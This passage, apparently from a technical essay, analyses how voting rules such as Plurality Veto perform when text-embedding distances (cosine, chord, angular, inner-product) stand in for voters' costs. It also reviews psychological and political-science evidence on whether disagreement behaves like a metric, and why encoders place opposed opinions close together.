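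The choice of formula is thus a choice about how bad it is for someone to be far from the outcome compared with being moderately far. Geometry can rule that a formula is or isn't a metric, but it cannot say whether a resident at 90 degrees loses 1.8 times, twice or 3.4 times as much as one at 45. Those are the ratios between the two losses by chord, angle and cosine. (The squared distances that underlie cosine distance also serve as a model of utility, which is a separate matter from whether they are metrics.)

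### What cosine distance costs the guarantee

A weaker form of the four-point inequality still gives a bound. Suppose that for some factor ρ of at least 1,

d(v,x) ≤ ρ × [d(v,y) + d(v′,y) + d(v′,x)]

for all voters v and v′ and all candidates x and y. The proof for Plurality Veto applies the inequality once for each pair of voters v and u, so the factor enters once. With w the winner and b the best candidate, each pair now satisfies

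d(v,w) ≤ ρ × [d(v,b) + 2d(u,b)],

and the sum over all pairs is SC(w) ≤ 3ρ × SC(b).

A value of ρ = 3 is enough for the square of any metric. If the three steps of the detour have lengths p, q and r in the original metric, the direct distance is at most p + q + r, so its square is at most 3(p² + q² + r²). Cosine distance is half the square of chord distance, so Plurality Veto guarantees a factor of 9 for it. No smaller ρ works for all embeddings. For four points evenly spaced on an arc, the ratio of the direct cosine distance to the detour is 1.33 with steps of 60 degrees and 2.49 with steps of 30, and it approaches 3 as the steps shrink. A vote among close variants of one draft can therefore come nearer to the worst case than a vote among very different proposals.

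*Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) proves a bound of 2τ² + τ for Plurality Matching, the earlier rule that attains the factor 3, when distances obey the ordinary triangle inequality up to a factor τ. Squared Euclidean distance has τ = 2, which gives 10, close to the 9 obtained from the four-point form. The bound is larger because the proof relaxes the triangle inequality twice in succession, whereas the four-point form relaxes it once.

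The value 9 also follows from results on fairness. A rule's fairness ratio compares the sum of the k largest costs under the winner with the smallest such sum that any candidate achieves, in the worst case over k. Gkatzelis and colleagues showed that this ratio is at most 3 for Plurality Matching. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, note that such a bound carries over to a large family of ways to combine costs, including the square root of the sum of their squares. (*Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* (2025) contains a similar result for pairing people with one another or with items.) The winner's root of summed squares is therefore at most three times the best, so its sum of squares is at most nine times the best.

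If every participant's own text is on the ballot, the bound for cosine distance falls to 4. u's favourite is then at u's own position, so the chord distance from v to the winner is at most the distance from v to u, which is at most the distance from v to b plus the distance from b to u. The square of a sum of two terms is at most twice the sum of their squares, so adding up the pairs gives 2 × 2 = 4. The corresponding factor for chord distance is 2.

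With two candidates and majority rule, we can find the exact worst case for squared distance. B is at 0 and A is at 1 on a line, with half of the voters at −0.207 and the other half at 0.5. The voters at 0.5 are indifferent but rank A first, so the vote is tied, and the tie goes to A. The average squared distance is 0.854 to A and 0.146 to B, a ratio of 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. In plain distance, the same positions give a ratio of 2.41.

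Anagnostides and colleagues found this value as a lower bound for squared Euclidean distance. A short argument shows that the distortion with two candidates cannot exceed it. Each voter u who prefers B can be paired with a different voter v who ranks A first, because A has at least half the votes. Suppose v and u are at distances a and b from B in the original metric. Then v is at most a from A, so u is at most b + 2a from A. The pair's squared distances sum to at most a² + (b + 2a)² for A and to a² + b² for B. The ratio of these two expressions is largest when b is about 0.414a, where it equals 3 + 2√2. Any unpaired supporters of A can only lower the ratio.

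Under cosine distance, the ratio approaches this value at small angles, where the sphere is nearly flat. With the voters placed in the same proportions along the arc, the ratio is 5.81 when the two statements are 10 degrees apart and 5.29 when they are 60 degrees apart.

For more than two candidates, these arguments show that the best factor a deterministic rule can guarantee for cosine distance is between 5.83 and 9. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a general lower bound of τ² + τ + 1, which is 7 for τ = 2, but it does not narrow this range because the distances that bring their example close to 7 are not the squares of any metric.

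Lotteries also have a weaker guarantee for cosine distance, where none can guarantee a factor below 3.41, than for chord and angular distance, where some guarantee less than 3. Swapping A and B in the two-candidate example produces the same tied ballots, so a lottery must use the same probabilities in both cases. In at least one of them, the worse candidate therefore gets at least half the probability, and the expected ratio is at least (5.83 + 1)/2 = 3.41.

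All these bounds apply to the same winner. If ballots are filled in by embedding distance, the candidate that Plurality Veto elects has at most 3 times the smallest total chord distance, at most 3 times the smallest total angle and at most 9 times the smallest total cosine distance. Because each distance has a maximum, each bound stops excluding candidates once the best candidate's average distance is large enough. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, for example, so once the best candidate's average is above 2/9, or 0.22, every candidate is within a factor of 9. If all voters are equally far from the best candidate, the cosine and chord bounds stop being informative at 39 degrees, while the angular bound remains informative up to 60 degrees. This is a practical reason to prefer angular distance for stating the guarantee.

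### Forcing a distance to obey

Failures of the triangle inequality are easy to repair, because many transformations make a distance satisfy it. For cosine distance, the square root works, and so does any smaller positive power. Powers above 1/2 fail because the result still grows faster than in proportion to the angle when angles are small. As the power approaches zero, the inequality holds by a wide margin, but the distances carry almost no information because all texts whose embeddings point in different directions end up nearly the same distance apart.

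Adding √2 − 1, or about 0.414, to every cosine distance between a voter and a candidate also ensures that the distances always satisfy the four-point inequality. The largest possible violation is 0.828, which occurs with three steps of 45 degrees. The constant appears once on the left of the inequality and three times on the right, so adding it offsets a violation of up to twice its value, or 0.828. The addition doesn't change the ballots or the best candidate, but it does change the ratios between costs. For example, costs of 0.1 and 0.8 differ by a factor of 8 before the addition and 2.4 after it.

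This repair yields a useful bound on cosine distance itself. Plurality Veto guarantees a factor of 3 for the shifted costs, and removing the constant again leaves

average cosine distance of the winner ≤ 3 × (that of the best candidate) + 0.83.

If the best candidate's average cosine distance is 0.3, the additive bound is 1.73. The factor of 9 gives a bound of 2.7, which exceeds the maximum cosine distance of 2. The additive bound is tighter whenever the best candidate's average is above 0.14.

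A more drastic change replaces the distance between two points with the longest step on the route that keeps its longest step as short as possible. Single-linkage clustering, a standard way to group texts into a tree, uses this distance. The new distance satisfies a stronger condition than the triangle inequality, since the distance between two points never exceeds the longer of the two steps of a detour through a third. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that for such distances, called ultra-metrics, Plurality Matching has a distortion of at most 2, the best possible for a deterministic rule.

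The new distance that gives the improvement from 3 to 2 can treat very different texts as close. If ten texts lie at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 degrees, it puts every pair 10 degrees apart, even the two at right angles, because each neighbouring pair is 10 degrees apart. Someone who wrote the first text would count as equally far from all the others. Unlike the square root or the added constant, the new distance can also change the ballots.

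A smaller distortion factor therefore doesn't show that a distance describes the voters better. A distance formula can guarantee the triangle inequality for any embeddings, so choosing a distance that is a metric gives no evidence about whether people's losses behave like one.

### Inner products

In some models, how much a voter likes a candidate is given by the inner product v · c of the voter's vector v and the candidate's vector c (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) instead of a distance. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study voting under this assumption, which is common in work on training language models from human feedback. They remark, without a proof, that the cost 1 − v · c satisfies the triangle inequality and so fits the metric model. Whether this is right depends on how the vectors are scaled.

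Their main results concern vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. One can think of the entries as shares: a voter divides a fixed amount of concern among several issues, and a candidate divides a fixed amount of attention among the same issues. For these vectors the four-point inequality does hold. Moving all its terms to one side turns it into

2 + v·x − v·y − v′·y − v′·x ≥ 0.

The left side is linear in each of the four vectors when the other three stay fixed. A linear expression on this set takes its smallest value at a corner, where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so it is enough to check the cases where all four vectors are corners. Each inner product is then 1 if the two vectors are the same corner and 0 otherwise. The left side could be negative only if all three subtracted products were 1. But then all four vectors are the same corner, so v·x is also 1 and the left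 side is 0.

Unlike an ordinary distance, this cost can be above zero between identical vectors. A voter with the shares (0.6, 0.4) has a cost of 0.48 for a candidate with the same shares but only 0.4 for a candidate with the shares (1, 0), so the voter prefers the more one-sided candidate. The theorem still applies, because a lemma in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) implies that these costs extend to a full metric in which the voter and the identical candidate are two different points.

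The remark is false for vectors of length one, the usual scaling for text embeddings. For these vectors, 1 − v · c is the cosine distance, which violates the triangle inequality in the example at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The distance from the first vector to the last is 1, but the three steps between them add up to only 0.402. Requiring non-negative entries would not help, since all four vectors already have them. Without scaling, 1 − v · c can be negative. For example, it equals 1 − 4 = −3 when a voter and a candidate both have the vector (2, 0).

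Even where the inequality holds, a bound on cost may be a poor guide to how satisfied people are. Ge and colleagues note that minimising this cost is not equivalent to maximising welfare, the sum of the voters' utilities. Each voter's cost and utility add up to 1, so the same candidate is best by both measures, but another candidate can be close to the best on cost and far from it on welfare. Suppose that 100 voters have a total utility of 10 for the best candidate and 1 for the winner. The total costs are then 90 and 99, so the winner's cost is only 1.1 times the lowest possible, but its welfare is a tenth of the highest possible. A guarantee of at most 3 times the lowest cost rules out no candidate here, because it allows a total cost of 270 and no candidate's can exceed 100.

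Ge and colleagues therefore bound the welfare ratio directly, in terms of the number of dimensions d. Under any deterministic rule, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to d². They propose a rule that picks a candidate with the largest entry in each dimension, then holds a plurality vote among those finalists. Its worst-case ratio grows at most in proportion to d³. With the best lottery, the ratio grows in proportion to √d. These rates do not depend on the number of voters or candidates, which helps when the candidates are all the answers a chatbot might give. But the bounds are weak at hundreds of dimensions, and the proofs require non-negative vectors, whereas text embeddings normally have both positive and negative entries.

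## Whether human disagreement behaves like a distance

With the right formula, distances between any embeddings obey the triangle inequality. But the theorem is about people's costs, which obey it only if two voters who are both happy with one statement also have similar costs for every other statement. Examining whether people meet this condition does not require an encoder.

### Opponents who accept the same vague statement

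Suppose the residents from the street example also consider the statement "The street should work better for everyone". A cyclist who wants the street closed to cars all week would sign it, and so would a shopkeeper whose customers arrive by car. On a scale from 0 to 10, each person's disagreement with it is 1. For closing the street all week, the cyclist's disagreement is 0 and the shopkeeper's is 9. The four-point inequality would limit the shopkeeper's disagreement to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The inequality fails because each of them reads their own plan into the vague statement. Anyone drafting a statement of common ground has good reason to write vague sentences like this.

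If an approval counts as a distance of 0 and a disapproval as a distance of 1, any two voters and two statements with three approvals and one disapproval violate the inequality, because 1 is more than 0 + 0 + 0. Two voters who approve of the same statement must therefore agree on all the others. This means the votes satisfy the inequality only if voters fall into camps whose members approve of exactly the same statements, with no statement approved by more than one camp. On a platform like Polis, the votes violate the inequality if opposing groups both approve of even one statement.

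The factor of 3 can then fail. Suppose 51 of 100 residents approve of both the closure and the vague statement but rank the closure first, while the other 49 approve only of the vague statement. Plurality Veto elects the closure, which has a social cost of 49. The vague statement has a social cost of 0, so no finite factor covers this case. Counting approvals would elect the vague statement, but Anshelevich and colleagues report that approval voting has unbounded distortion in the metric model.

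One could defend the metric model by arguing that the cyclist's cost for the vague statement is much higher than 1, because the cars will stay if it wins. This is plausible if people are judging what will happen to the street, but less so if they are judging which text they would sign. Votes may also be too coarse to show a violation. If residents approve of any statement whose cost to them is at most 5, then costs of 3, 3, 3 and 9 produce three approvals and one disapproval, even though they satisfy the inequality 9 ≤ 3 + 3 + 3.

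### What psychologists found about similarity

Psychologists have long argued over a related question, whether people's judgments of similarity behave like distances. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) objected to three properties of a distance. Some objects are easier than others to recognise as identical to themselves, so the distance from an object to itself varies between objects. Similarity also depends on direction, since people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. His objection to the triangle inequality adapts an example from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar.

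The first two objections do not affect the distortion theorem, which only needs distances between voters and candidates. Kempe notes that filling in the other distances by shortest paths gives symmetry automatically. The third objection does matter, and it has the same structure as the vague statement, since Cuba is close to each of the other two countries for a different reason. Tversky wrote that such examples do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality but indicate that it should not be a cornerstone of models of similarity.

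He proposed comparing objects by their features instead, with one weight for features that only the first object has and another for features that only the second has. In the street example, suppose a voter's disagreement with a statement is α for each thing the voter wants and the statement omits, plus β for each thing the statement demands and the voter does not want. The cyclist wants only the closure, the shopkeeper wants only an open road, and the vague statement mentions neither. Each voter's disagreement with the vague statement is therefore α, while disagreement with the closure is 0 for the cyclist and α + β for the shopkeeper. The four-point inequality requires α + β ≤ 2α, so it holds only if an unwanted demand is no worse than an omission. A voter who would accept a statement that omits their favourite measure, but would never sign one containing a measure they oppose, does not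 fit the metric model.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, point out that Tversky's argument against the inequality was only an anecdote. They also review attempts to explain apparent violations within a space. Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that people compare two objects only on the dimensions they have in common, so Cuba and Russia are close in politics and their locations don't count. Nosofsky's model can explain the same effect by shifts in attention between dimensions. Yearsley and colleagues object that neither model predicts which dimensions people will use. Even if one of these explanations is right, voters' costs need not fit a single metric if they judge one statement on some dimensions and the next on others.

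They then tested the inequality on 431 people. Following a law proposed by Shepard, they assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, which turns the triangle inequality into a rule about products:

similarity(A,C) ≥ similarity(A,B) × similarity(B,C).

Participants rated the similarity of pairs of countries or of everyday things, such as a razor, a knife and a fork, from 1 to 9, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Ratings of 7, 7 and 3, for example, become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which violates the rule because 0.25 is less than 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The researchers report that people's ratings can violate the rule, but they chose triplets in which they expected two similar pairs and one dissimilar pair, so the experiment doesn't measure how common violations are. An earlier study that they cite found violations in at most 0.13% of cases, but it computed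 similarities from lists of features instead of asking people to rate them.

The result also depends on how one converts ratings to distances. Yearsley and colleagues note that replacing the exponential curve with a bell-shaped one gives a weaker rule, which some of the violating triplets could satisfy. Tversky had already warned that the triangle inequality is hard to refute with data on an interval scale, where differences have meaning but the zero point is arbitrary. Most rating scales are interval scales at best.

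### A constant that repairs any rating scale

Suppose that people rate the cost of each statement from 0 to 10, and we add 5 to every rating. As with cosine distance in the previous section, adding a constant offsets any violation of up to twice that constant, which here is 10. No violation can be larger, because no rating exceeds 10. For the shopkeeper, the inequality becomes 14 ≤ 6 + 6 + 5. The ballots and the best statement stay the same, so adding 5 seems to make the theorem apply with no drawback.

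The repair makes the theorem uninformative. All costs are now between 5 and 15, so every statement's social cost is at most three times that of any other, and even a rule that ignored the ballots would have the same guarantee.

Suppose all costs on a scale lie between m and M, with m above zero. If M ≤ 3m, the four-point inequality always holds, because its right side is at least 3m. But every candidate's social cost is then at most M/m ≤ 3 times the lowest. If M > 3m, the inequality can fail, for instance with three costs of m and one of M. A guarantee of a factor of 3 can therefore rule out candidates only when M > 3m, which is also when the inequality can fail. The bound of M/m holds for any rule, whether or not the costs are distances. If people rate costs from 1 to 5, even the worst statement has at most five times the lowest social cost.

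Nor does it help to remove the constant again afterwards. On the 0-to-10 scale, the bound for Plurality Veto becomes

average cost of the winner ≤ 3 × (average cost of the best candidate) + 10,

and no average can exceed 10 anyway. A smaller constant is sometimes enough. With the cyclist and the shopkeeper the largest violation is 9 − 2 = 7, so we need to add only 3.5, which gives + 7 in place of + 10. Even this bound excludes candidates only if the best one has an average cost below 1.

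A meaningful test therefore needs a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. Zero could mean, for example, that a voter would not change a word of the statement. Without such a zero, calling one candidate "three times as costly" as another is also meaningless. Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, dealt with the same difficulty by testing the inequality together with a second assumption, segmental additivity. It requires that, along certain paths, if b lies between a and c, the distance from a to c equals the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Adding a constant to all distances breaks this equality, so it can no longer be used to repair violations of the triangle inequality. Their stimuli included house plants, schematic faces and histograms with two separable attributes. Using this approach in a vote would require statements that clearly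 lie between others for the voters concerned.

### Harmless penalties and unequal intensities

The guarantee still holds under some departures from pure distance. A badly drafted statement x might add a penalty q(x) to every voter's cost, whatever they think of its content. The left side of the four-point inequality then rises by q(x) and the right side by q(x) + 2q(y), so the inequality still holds as long as no penalty is negative. The same reasoning applies to an extra cost that one voter attaches to every statement. In both cases the factor of 3 applies to the total costs, provided that voters rank statements by them.

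A bonus is less safe because it can make the inequality fail. If everyone likes statement y more than its distance implies, by an amount b, the right side falls by 2b. The vague statement is an example.

Differences in how much people care are a more serious problem. Suppose a voter's cost is s(v) × d(v,x), where d is a metric and s(v) is the voter's intensity. Two residents may be at the same point and submit the same ballot, even though the outcome affects one of them every day and the other hardly at all. Let r be the largest ratio between any two voters' intensities, so that s(v) ≤ r × s(u) for all v and u.

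The intensities do not affect the ballots, so the veto procedure produces the same winner w and the same pairs of voters v and u as before. In each pair, d(v,w) ≤ d(v,b) + 2d(u,b), where b is now the candidate with the lowest social cost after weighting. Multiplying by v's intensity gives

s(v)d(v,w) ≤ s(v)d(v,b) + 2s(v)d(u,b)
≤ s(v)d(v,b) + 2r × s(u)d(u,b).

The second line replaces v's intensity with u's in the last term, which costs a factor of at most r. Every voter appears once as v and once as u, so the sum over all pairs is

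SC(w) ≤ (1 + 2r) × SC(b).

The bound is 3 if everyone cares equally, 5 for r = 2 and 21 for r = 10. For r > 1, it is lower than the 3r given by the general factor ρ in the previous section, because only the term for u's distance passes from one voter to another.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio, even with two candidates. In the tied vote from the first section, multiplying the costs of the voters at B by k raised the ratio to 2k + 1, which equals this bound when r = k. If the rule breaks ties in favour of B, the mirror image of the example gives the same ratio. A coin toss between the two candidates has an expected ratio of 1 + r, and no lottery has a lower expected ratio in both the example and its mirror image.

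We could try to solve this by asking people how strongly they prefer one statement to another. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) defines the strength of a preference as the ratio of the voter's distances to the two candidates. With two candidates, knowing only which voters are at least 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times as far from one candidate as from the other lowers the distortion from 3 to 1.83. Knowing the exact strengths gives a distortion of √2 with two candidates and 2 with more than two.

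These improvements shrink as the ballot grows if voters only mark which preferences are strong. For such ballots, *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) proves a lower bound of

1 + 2 × max(α, (1 − αᵏ)/(1 + αᵏ)),

where α is the ratio of distances that counts as strong and k is half the number of candidates, rounded down. With two candidates and the best choice of α, this is again 1.83. It rises to about 2.41 with ten candidates and 2.78 with fifty, close to the 3 that rankings alone can guarantee.

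More importantly, each of these strengths is a ratio of one voter's own costs, so it cannot be used to tell how much that voter cares compared with others. Abramowitz and colleagues say that they have no information about how different voters' costs compare, and that only the shared metric connects those costs. If voters' intensities differ by an unknown factor, the improved bounds fail for the same reason as the original one.

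### Distance or direction

Political scientists have tested whether voters choose the nearest candidate. The main alternatives are directional voting and discounting. Suppose positions on an issue run from −5 to 5, with a neutral point at 0, and a voter at 2 is choosing between candidates at 2 and 5. A proximity voter chooses the candidate at 2. In the directional theory, which Rabinowitz and Macdonald proposed in 1989, a voter scores each candidate by multiplying the candidate's position by their own. The candidate at 5 scores 10 and the candidate at 2 scores 4, so the voter prefers the more extreme candidate on their side of the issue. A discounting voter expects politicians to achieve only part of what they promise. If current policy is at 0 and politicians achieve half the change they promise, the candidate at 5 would move policy to 2.5 and the candidate at 2 would move it to 1. This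 voter also chooses the candidate at 5, because 2.5 is closer to 2 than 1 is.

The evidence is mixed, partly because the theories often predict the same vote. If the candidates stood at −3 and 3, the voter at 2 would choose the one at 3 under all three theories. In *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2008) counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles that tried to decide between the theories, using data from more than 20 countries. They argued that existing data and methods could not settle the question. *Representation in Congressional Campaigns* used surveys from 95 US Senate races between 1988 and 1992 and found support for discounting or directional voting over proximity. Voters in these races rewarded candidates who took clearly non-centrist positions on the side their constituency favoured. *Direction Versus Proximity* (2009) considers many tests on observational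 data inconclusive because the scales are limited, causes can run both ways and different theories fit the same data.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can place the candidates where the theories make different predictions. Experiments by Tomz and Van Houweling and by Claassen found that proximity outweighs the other considerations, by a margin that varies among groups of voters. In *It's My Party and I'll Vote How I Want to*, however, Knight, Li and Woodworth (2017) report experimental evidence of directional voting in two-candidate elections. A reasonable reading is that distance describes many voters but not a substantial minority. These studies concern candidates for office, and people may think differently when choosing a statement to sign.

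Neither alternative necessarily breaks the four-point inequality. Discounting voters still choose by distance, but from the policy they expect and not from the one promised. If they all expect the same policy from each candidate, the metric model holds with the candidates at those points. For directional voters on the scale above, we can define the cost as 25 − v × x, which is never negative. The four-point inequality then becomes

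y(v + v′) + x(v′ − v) ≤ 50.

Since |x| and |y| are at most 5, the left side is at most 5 × (|v + v′| + |v′ − v|). The sum in brackets is twice the larger of |v| and |v′|, so it is at most 10 and the inequality holds. Plurality Veto's factor of 3 therefore still holds for these costs, although its winner may be quite far from the voters' own positions.

Directional voting is a bigger problem for someone who infers costs from positions. A resident who writes "Fewer cars at weekends would be nice" may rank closing the street all week above closing it at weekends, because the stronger proposal goes further in the direction the resident favours. Software that ranked the proposals by their distance from the resident's text would then predict the wrong ranking, even if its encoder placed every text perfectly.

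### Guarantees without a metric

If we drop the metric and assume nothing else, rankings give no guarantee, because one voter might care more than everyone else together. The usual substitute is to assume that each voter has non-negative utilities for the candidates that sum to 1. Distortion is then the worst-case ratio of the highest possible welfare to the winner's welfare. This normalization gives voters equal influence for the sake of fairness, without assuming that they care equally.

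The vague statement does limited harm in this model. Suppose half of the voters approve of both the closure and the vague statement, so each is worth 1/2 to them, and the other half give their whole utility of 1 to the vague statement. The average utility is then 1/4 for the closure and 3/4 for the vague statement. If a tied vote goes to the closure, voters get a third of the utility the vague statement would have given them, whereas the ratio of disapprovals was infinite.

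The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of candidates grows. Under plurality voting with n voters and m candidates, the winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, each of whom has a utility of at least 1/m for it. Its welfare is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's can exceed n. The best candidate's welfare can thus be at most m² times the winner's, or 2,500 times for fifty statements. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule improves on this by more than a constant factor, and in their example the loss with fifty statements is a factor of roughly 600. The best lotteries achieve a factor proportional to √m.

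Plurality Veto does much worse here, since its factor can grow with the number of voters. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) proves this with ballots on which nearly everyone ranks the same compromise second. Suppose there are 1,000 voters and five statements. Four statements are each the favourite of 249 voters, and the remaining four voters rank the fifth statement, the compromise, first. If the lower rankings are arranged suitably, Plurality Veto must elect the compromise. If the 996 voters care only about their favourites and the other four value all five statements equally, the compromise has a welfare of 0.8, while each of the other statements has nearly 250, about 312 times as much.

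The same outcome looks harmless when measured by cost. Suppose each of the 996 voters has a cost of 0 for their favourite and 1 for everything else, and the other four have a cost of 1 for every statement. These costs obey the four-point inequality because the voters fall into separate camps. The compromise has a total cost of 1,000 and each of the other statements 751, a ratio of only 1.33. Rankings cannot show whether a shared second choice is a real compromise or something nobody wants, and the size of the error depends heavily on which of the two models is used.

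### Linear utilities over embeddings

Bounds on welfare need not depend on the number of statements, m, if utilities have more structure than a fixed total. Ge and colleagues assume that a voter's utility for a statement is the inner product of two non-negative vectors. When the entries of each vector sum to 1, the corresponding costs also obey the four-point inequality, but the bounds here are on welfare, not cost. Adding a paraphrase of every statement doubles m and therefore quadruples the unit-sum bound of m², but it leaves the number of dimensions, d, unchanged.

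| Assumption about the vectors | Deterministic rules | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Entries sum to 1, rule knows the statements' vectors | between d² and d³ | √d |
| Length one, rule knows the statements' vectors | between d^1.5 and d² | between d^0.25 and √d |
| Either scaling, rule does not know the vectors | no bound in terms of d known | at most d |

The table's entries are growth rates, so they hold up to a constant factor. The d³ comes from the rule that picks the statement with the largest entry in each of the d dimensions as a finalist, then holds a plurality vote among the finalists. If a voter's entries sum to 1, at least one of them is 1/d or more. Ge and colleagues also assume that every voter's vector is a mixture of the statements' vectors, so the finalist for that dimension also has an entry of at least 1/d there. The voter's utility for that finalist is therefore at least 1/d².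 With n voters and at most d finalists, the winner gets at least n/d votes and has a welfare of at least n/d³. No statement's welfare can exceed n, so the distortion is at most d³.

The lottery with the √d rate guarantees a factor of at most 2√d, which is about 6 for ten dimensions and 45 for 512. Half the time, it draws from small committees of popular statements, chosen so that there is no other statement that too many voters prefer to the whole committee. The rest of the time, it draws from a fixed mixture of statements whose average vector is as even as possible across the dimensions, so every voter gets at least a little benefit.

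Ge and colleagues also tested voting rules on 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion, taken from the generative social choice study. They embedded the statements and used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the few dimensions along which the texts differ most. For each rule, they then searched for the voter vectors consistent with the rankings that made the rule's winner look worst. They compared standard rules with rules that minimise this worst case for the given ballots, and repeated the comparison on ratings of 25 films by 100 voters.

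The rules tailored to the ballots did best, and their advantage seemed to grow with the number of dimensions. The worst-case distortion fell as dimensions were added, even though the theoretical lower bounds rise. Plain plurality did surprisingly well on the utilities themselves, without a search for the worst case. Rankings therefore lose less on these data than the theory allows. But five statements span at most five dimensions, so we cannot learn from the survey what happens with hundreds. The experiment also measures the loss from using rankings on the assumption that utilities are linear in the vectors, and does not test whether people's ratings have that form.

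### Rules that hedge between the two models

An organiser who doubts the metric model can still keep some of its guarantee. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah argue that it can be hard to tell in advance whether the metric assumption holds, since voters may be influenced by, for instance, whom their friends support or whether they trust a candidate. Shah also notes that rules designed for one model can do poorly in the other.

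Their deterministic solution, Pruned Plurality Veto, first removes every candidate whose number of first places is below a threshold and then runs Plurality Veto on the rest. The threshold depends on a parameter ε and is n/(7m) for ε = 1. Every remaining candidate has enough supporters to keep the utilitarian factor at or below 7m². Removing the others raises the metric factor from 3 to 10, because the best remaining candidate's total distance to the voters may be up to 10/3 times that of the best candidate overall. In the example with 1,000 voters, the threshold is 29 first places. The compromise has only four first places, so the rule removes it and elects one of the four favourites.

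The paper proves that some loss in the metric model is unavoidable, since any deterministic rule whose utilitarian factor grows more slowly than m²√m must have a metric distortion above 3.

A lottery can hedge with a smaller loss. The Truncated Harmonic rule finds the winner of Plurality Veto and draws one voter at random. It usually keeps that winner, but with a small probability it switches to a statement the drawn voter ranks higher, most often the voter's favourite. For ε = 1 its metric factor is 4, and its utilitarian factor grows only slightly faster than √m. In the same example it adopts a voter's favourite about 7% of the time, which raises the expected welfare from 0.8 to about 19 and reduces the loss from a factor of 312 to about 13.

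## Whether embedding distance tracks disagreement or only topic and wording

Even if people's costs behave like distances, an encoder's distances can replace those costs only if they are smaller for the statements a person would rather sign. The invented encoder in the weekend example failed this condition because its distances depended mainly on wording, and real encoders can fail in the same way.

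### Why encoders place opposed opinions close together

Most encoders for search and similarity learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give a common form of the loss that this training reduces. For a text q with the partner p⁺, it is

−log [ exp(s(q,p⁺)) / (exp(s(q,p⁺)) + Σ exp(s(q,p⁻))) ],

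where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over the negatives p⁻, texts that should end up far from q. The loss falls as q moves towards its partner and away from the negatives. In the original version of the method, the negatives are the partners of other texts, picked at random. Most of them are about other subjects, so an encoder can reach a low loss by recognising what a text is about. It seldom meets a negative that contradicts q in q's own words.

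Developers of search tools also have a reason to want opposed opinions close together. Someone who types "Should the town close our street to cars?" wants arguments on both sides. If the case for closure and the case against it each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the question, their cosine similarity with each other is at least 0.62 by Schubert's inequality.

The usual benchmarks do not penalise this. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) ranks current models on classification, clustering, textual similarity, pair classification and retrieval, none of which measures whether the same person would endorse two texts. Textual similarity comes closest, but its rating scale mainly rewards a shared topic, as Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, two texts on different topics score 0, two that share some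 details score 0.4, and two that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important score 0.6. A text and its contradiction are on the same topic, so they cannot get the lowest score.

Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated on this scale, used a program to negate one sentence of each pair, and checked whether encoders placed the original sentence nearer to its partner or to its negation. The negation was nearer in 52% of cases for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% for pairs rated above 0.8, which are near-paraphrases. So the encoders place a sentence about as near to its negation as to a sentence that people rate as mostly the same in meaning.

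Human raters can also score opposing arguments as moderately similar. In *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog* (2017), raters scored pairs of arguments from online debates on a scale from 0 to 5. One pair about gay marriage scored near 3 although the speakers were on opposite sides, because both arguments were about extending marriage rights to everyone. An encoder that reproduced these ratings would still put the two opponents at a middling distance. An encoder trained on such ratings can also be less accurate on a new topic. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) trained an encoder on two of the three topics in a similar collection and tested it on the third, and its rank correlation with the human ratings fell by about 7 points.

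### Splitting similarity into preference and nuisance

Blair and colleagues give a formal account of the problem in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They assume that, on any one topic, a few directions in the embedding space carry people's stances and values. They call these directions the preference subspace. All the remaining directions carry what they call nuisance, such as wording and style. Let a be the embedding of a participant's anchor text, p that of a statement the participant prefers and n that of one the participant likes less, all of length one. Write a₁, p₁ and n₁ for the parts inside the preference subspace and a₂, p₂ and n₂ for the parts outside it. The cosine margin, meaning the amount by which the preferred statement is more similar to the anchor text, is then

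s(a,p) − s(a,n) = a₁ · (p₁ − n₁) + a₂ · (p₂ − n₂).

The first term is the preference part of the margin and the second is the nuisance part. The split is exact because the two sets of directions are at right angles to each other. If the sum is positive, cosine similarity ranks the two statements in the same order as the participant does.

In their model of what people want, a statement's utility is minus the squared distance to the participant within the preference subspace. The difference in utility between the two statements is then

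2 × a₁ · (p₁ − n₁) + |n₁|² − |p₁|².

This expression contains nothing from outside the subspace. Cosine similarity therefore makes two errors: it leaves out the difference between the squared lengths, and it adds the nuisance part at full weight. (Costs in this model are squared distances, so even a perfect measurement of them would give Plurality Veto a factor of 9 instead of 3.)

Differences in topic and wording can affect the distance between embeddings more than differences in stance. Suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first represents the stance on closing the street, and the other two represent topic and wording.

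- The anchor text is (0.28, 0.96, 0).
- A near-copy with the opposite stance is (−0.28, 0.96, 0).
- A statement with the same stance in other words is (0.28, 0.768, 0.576).

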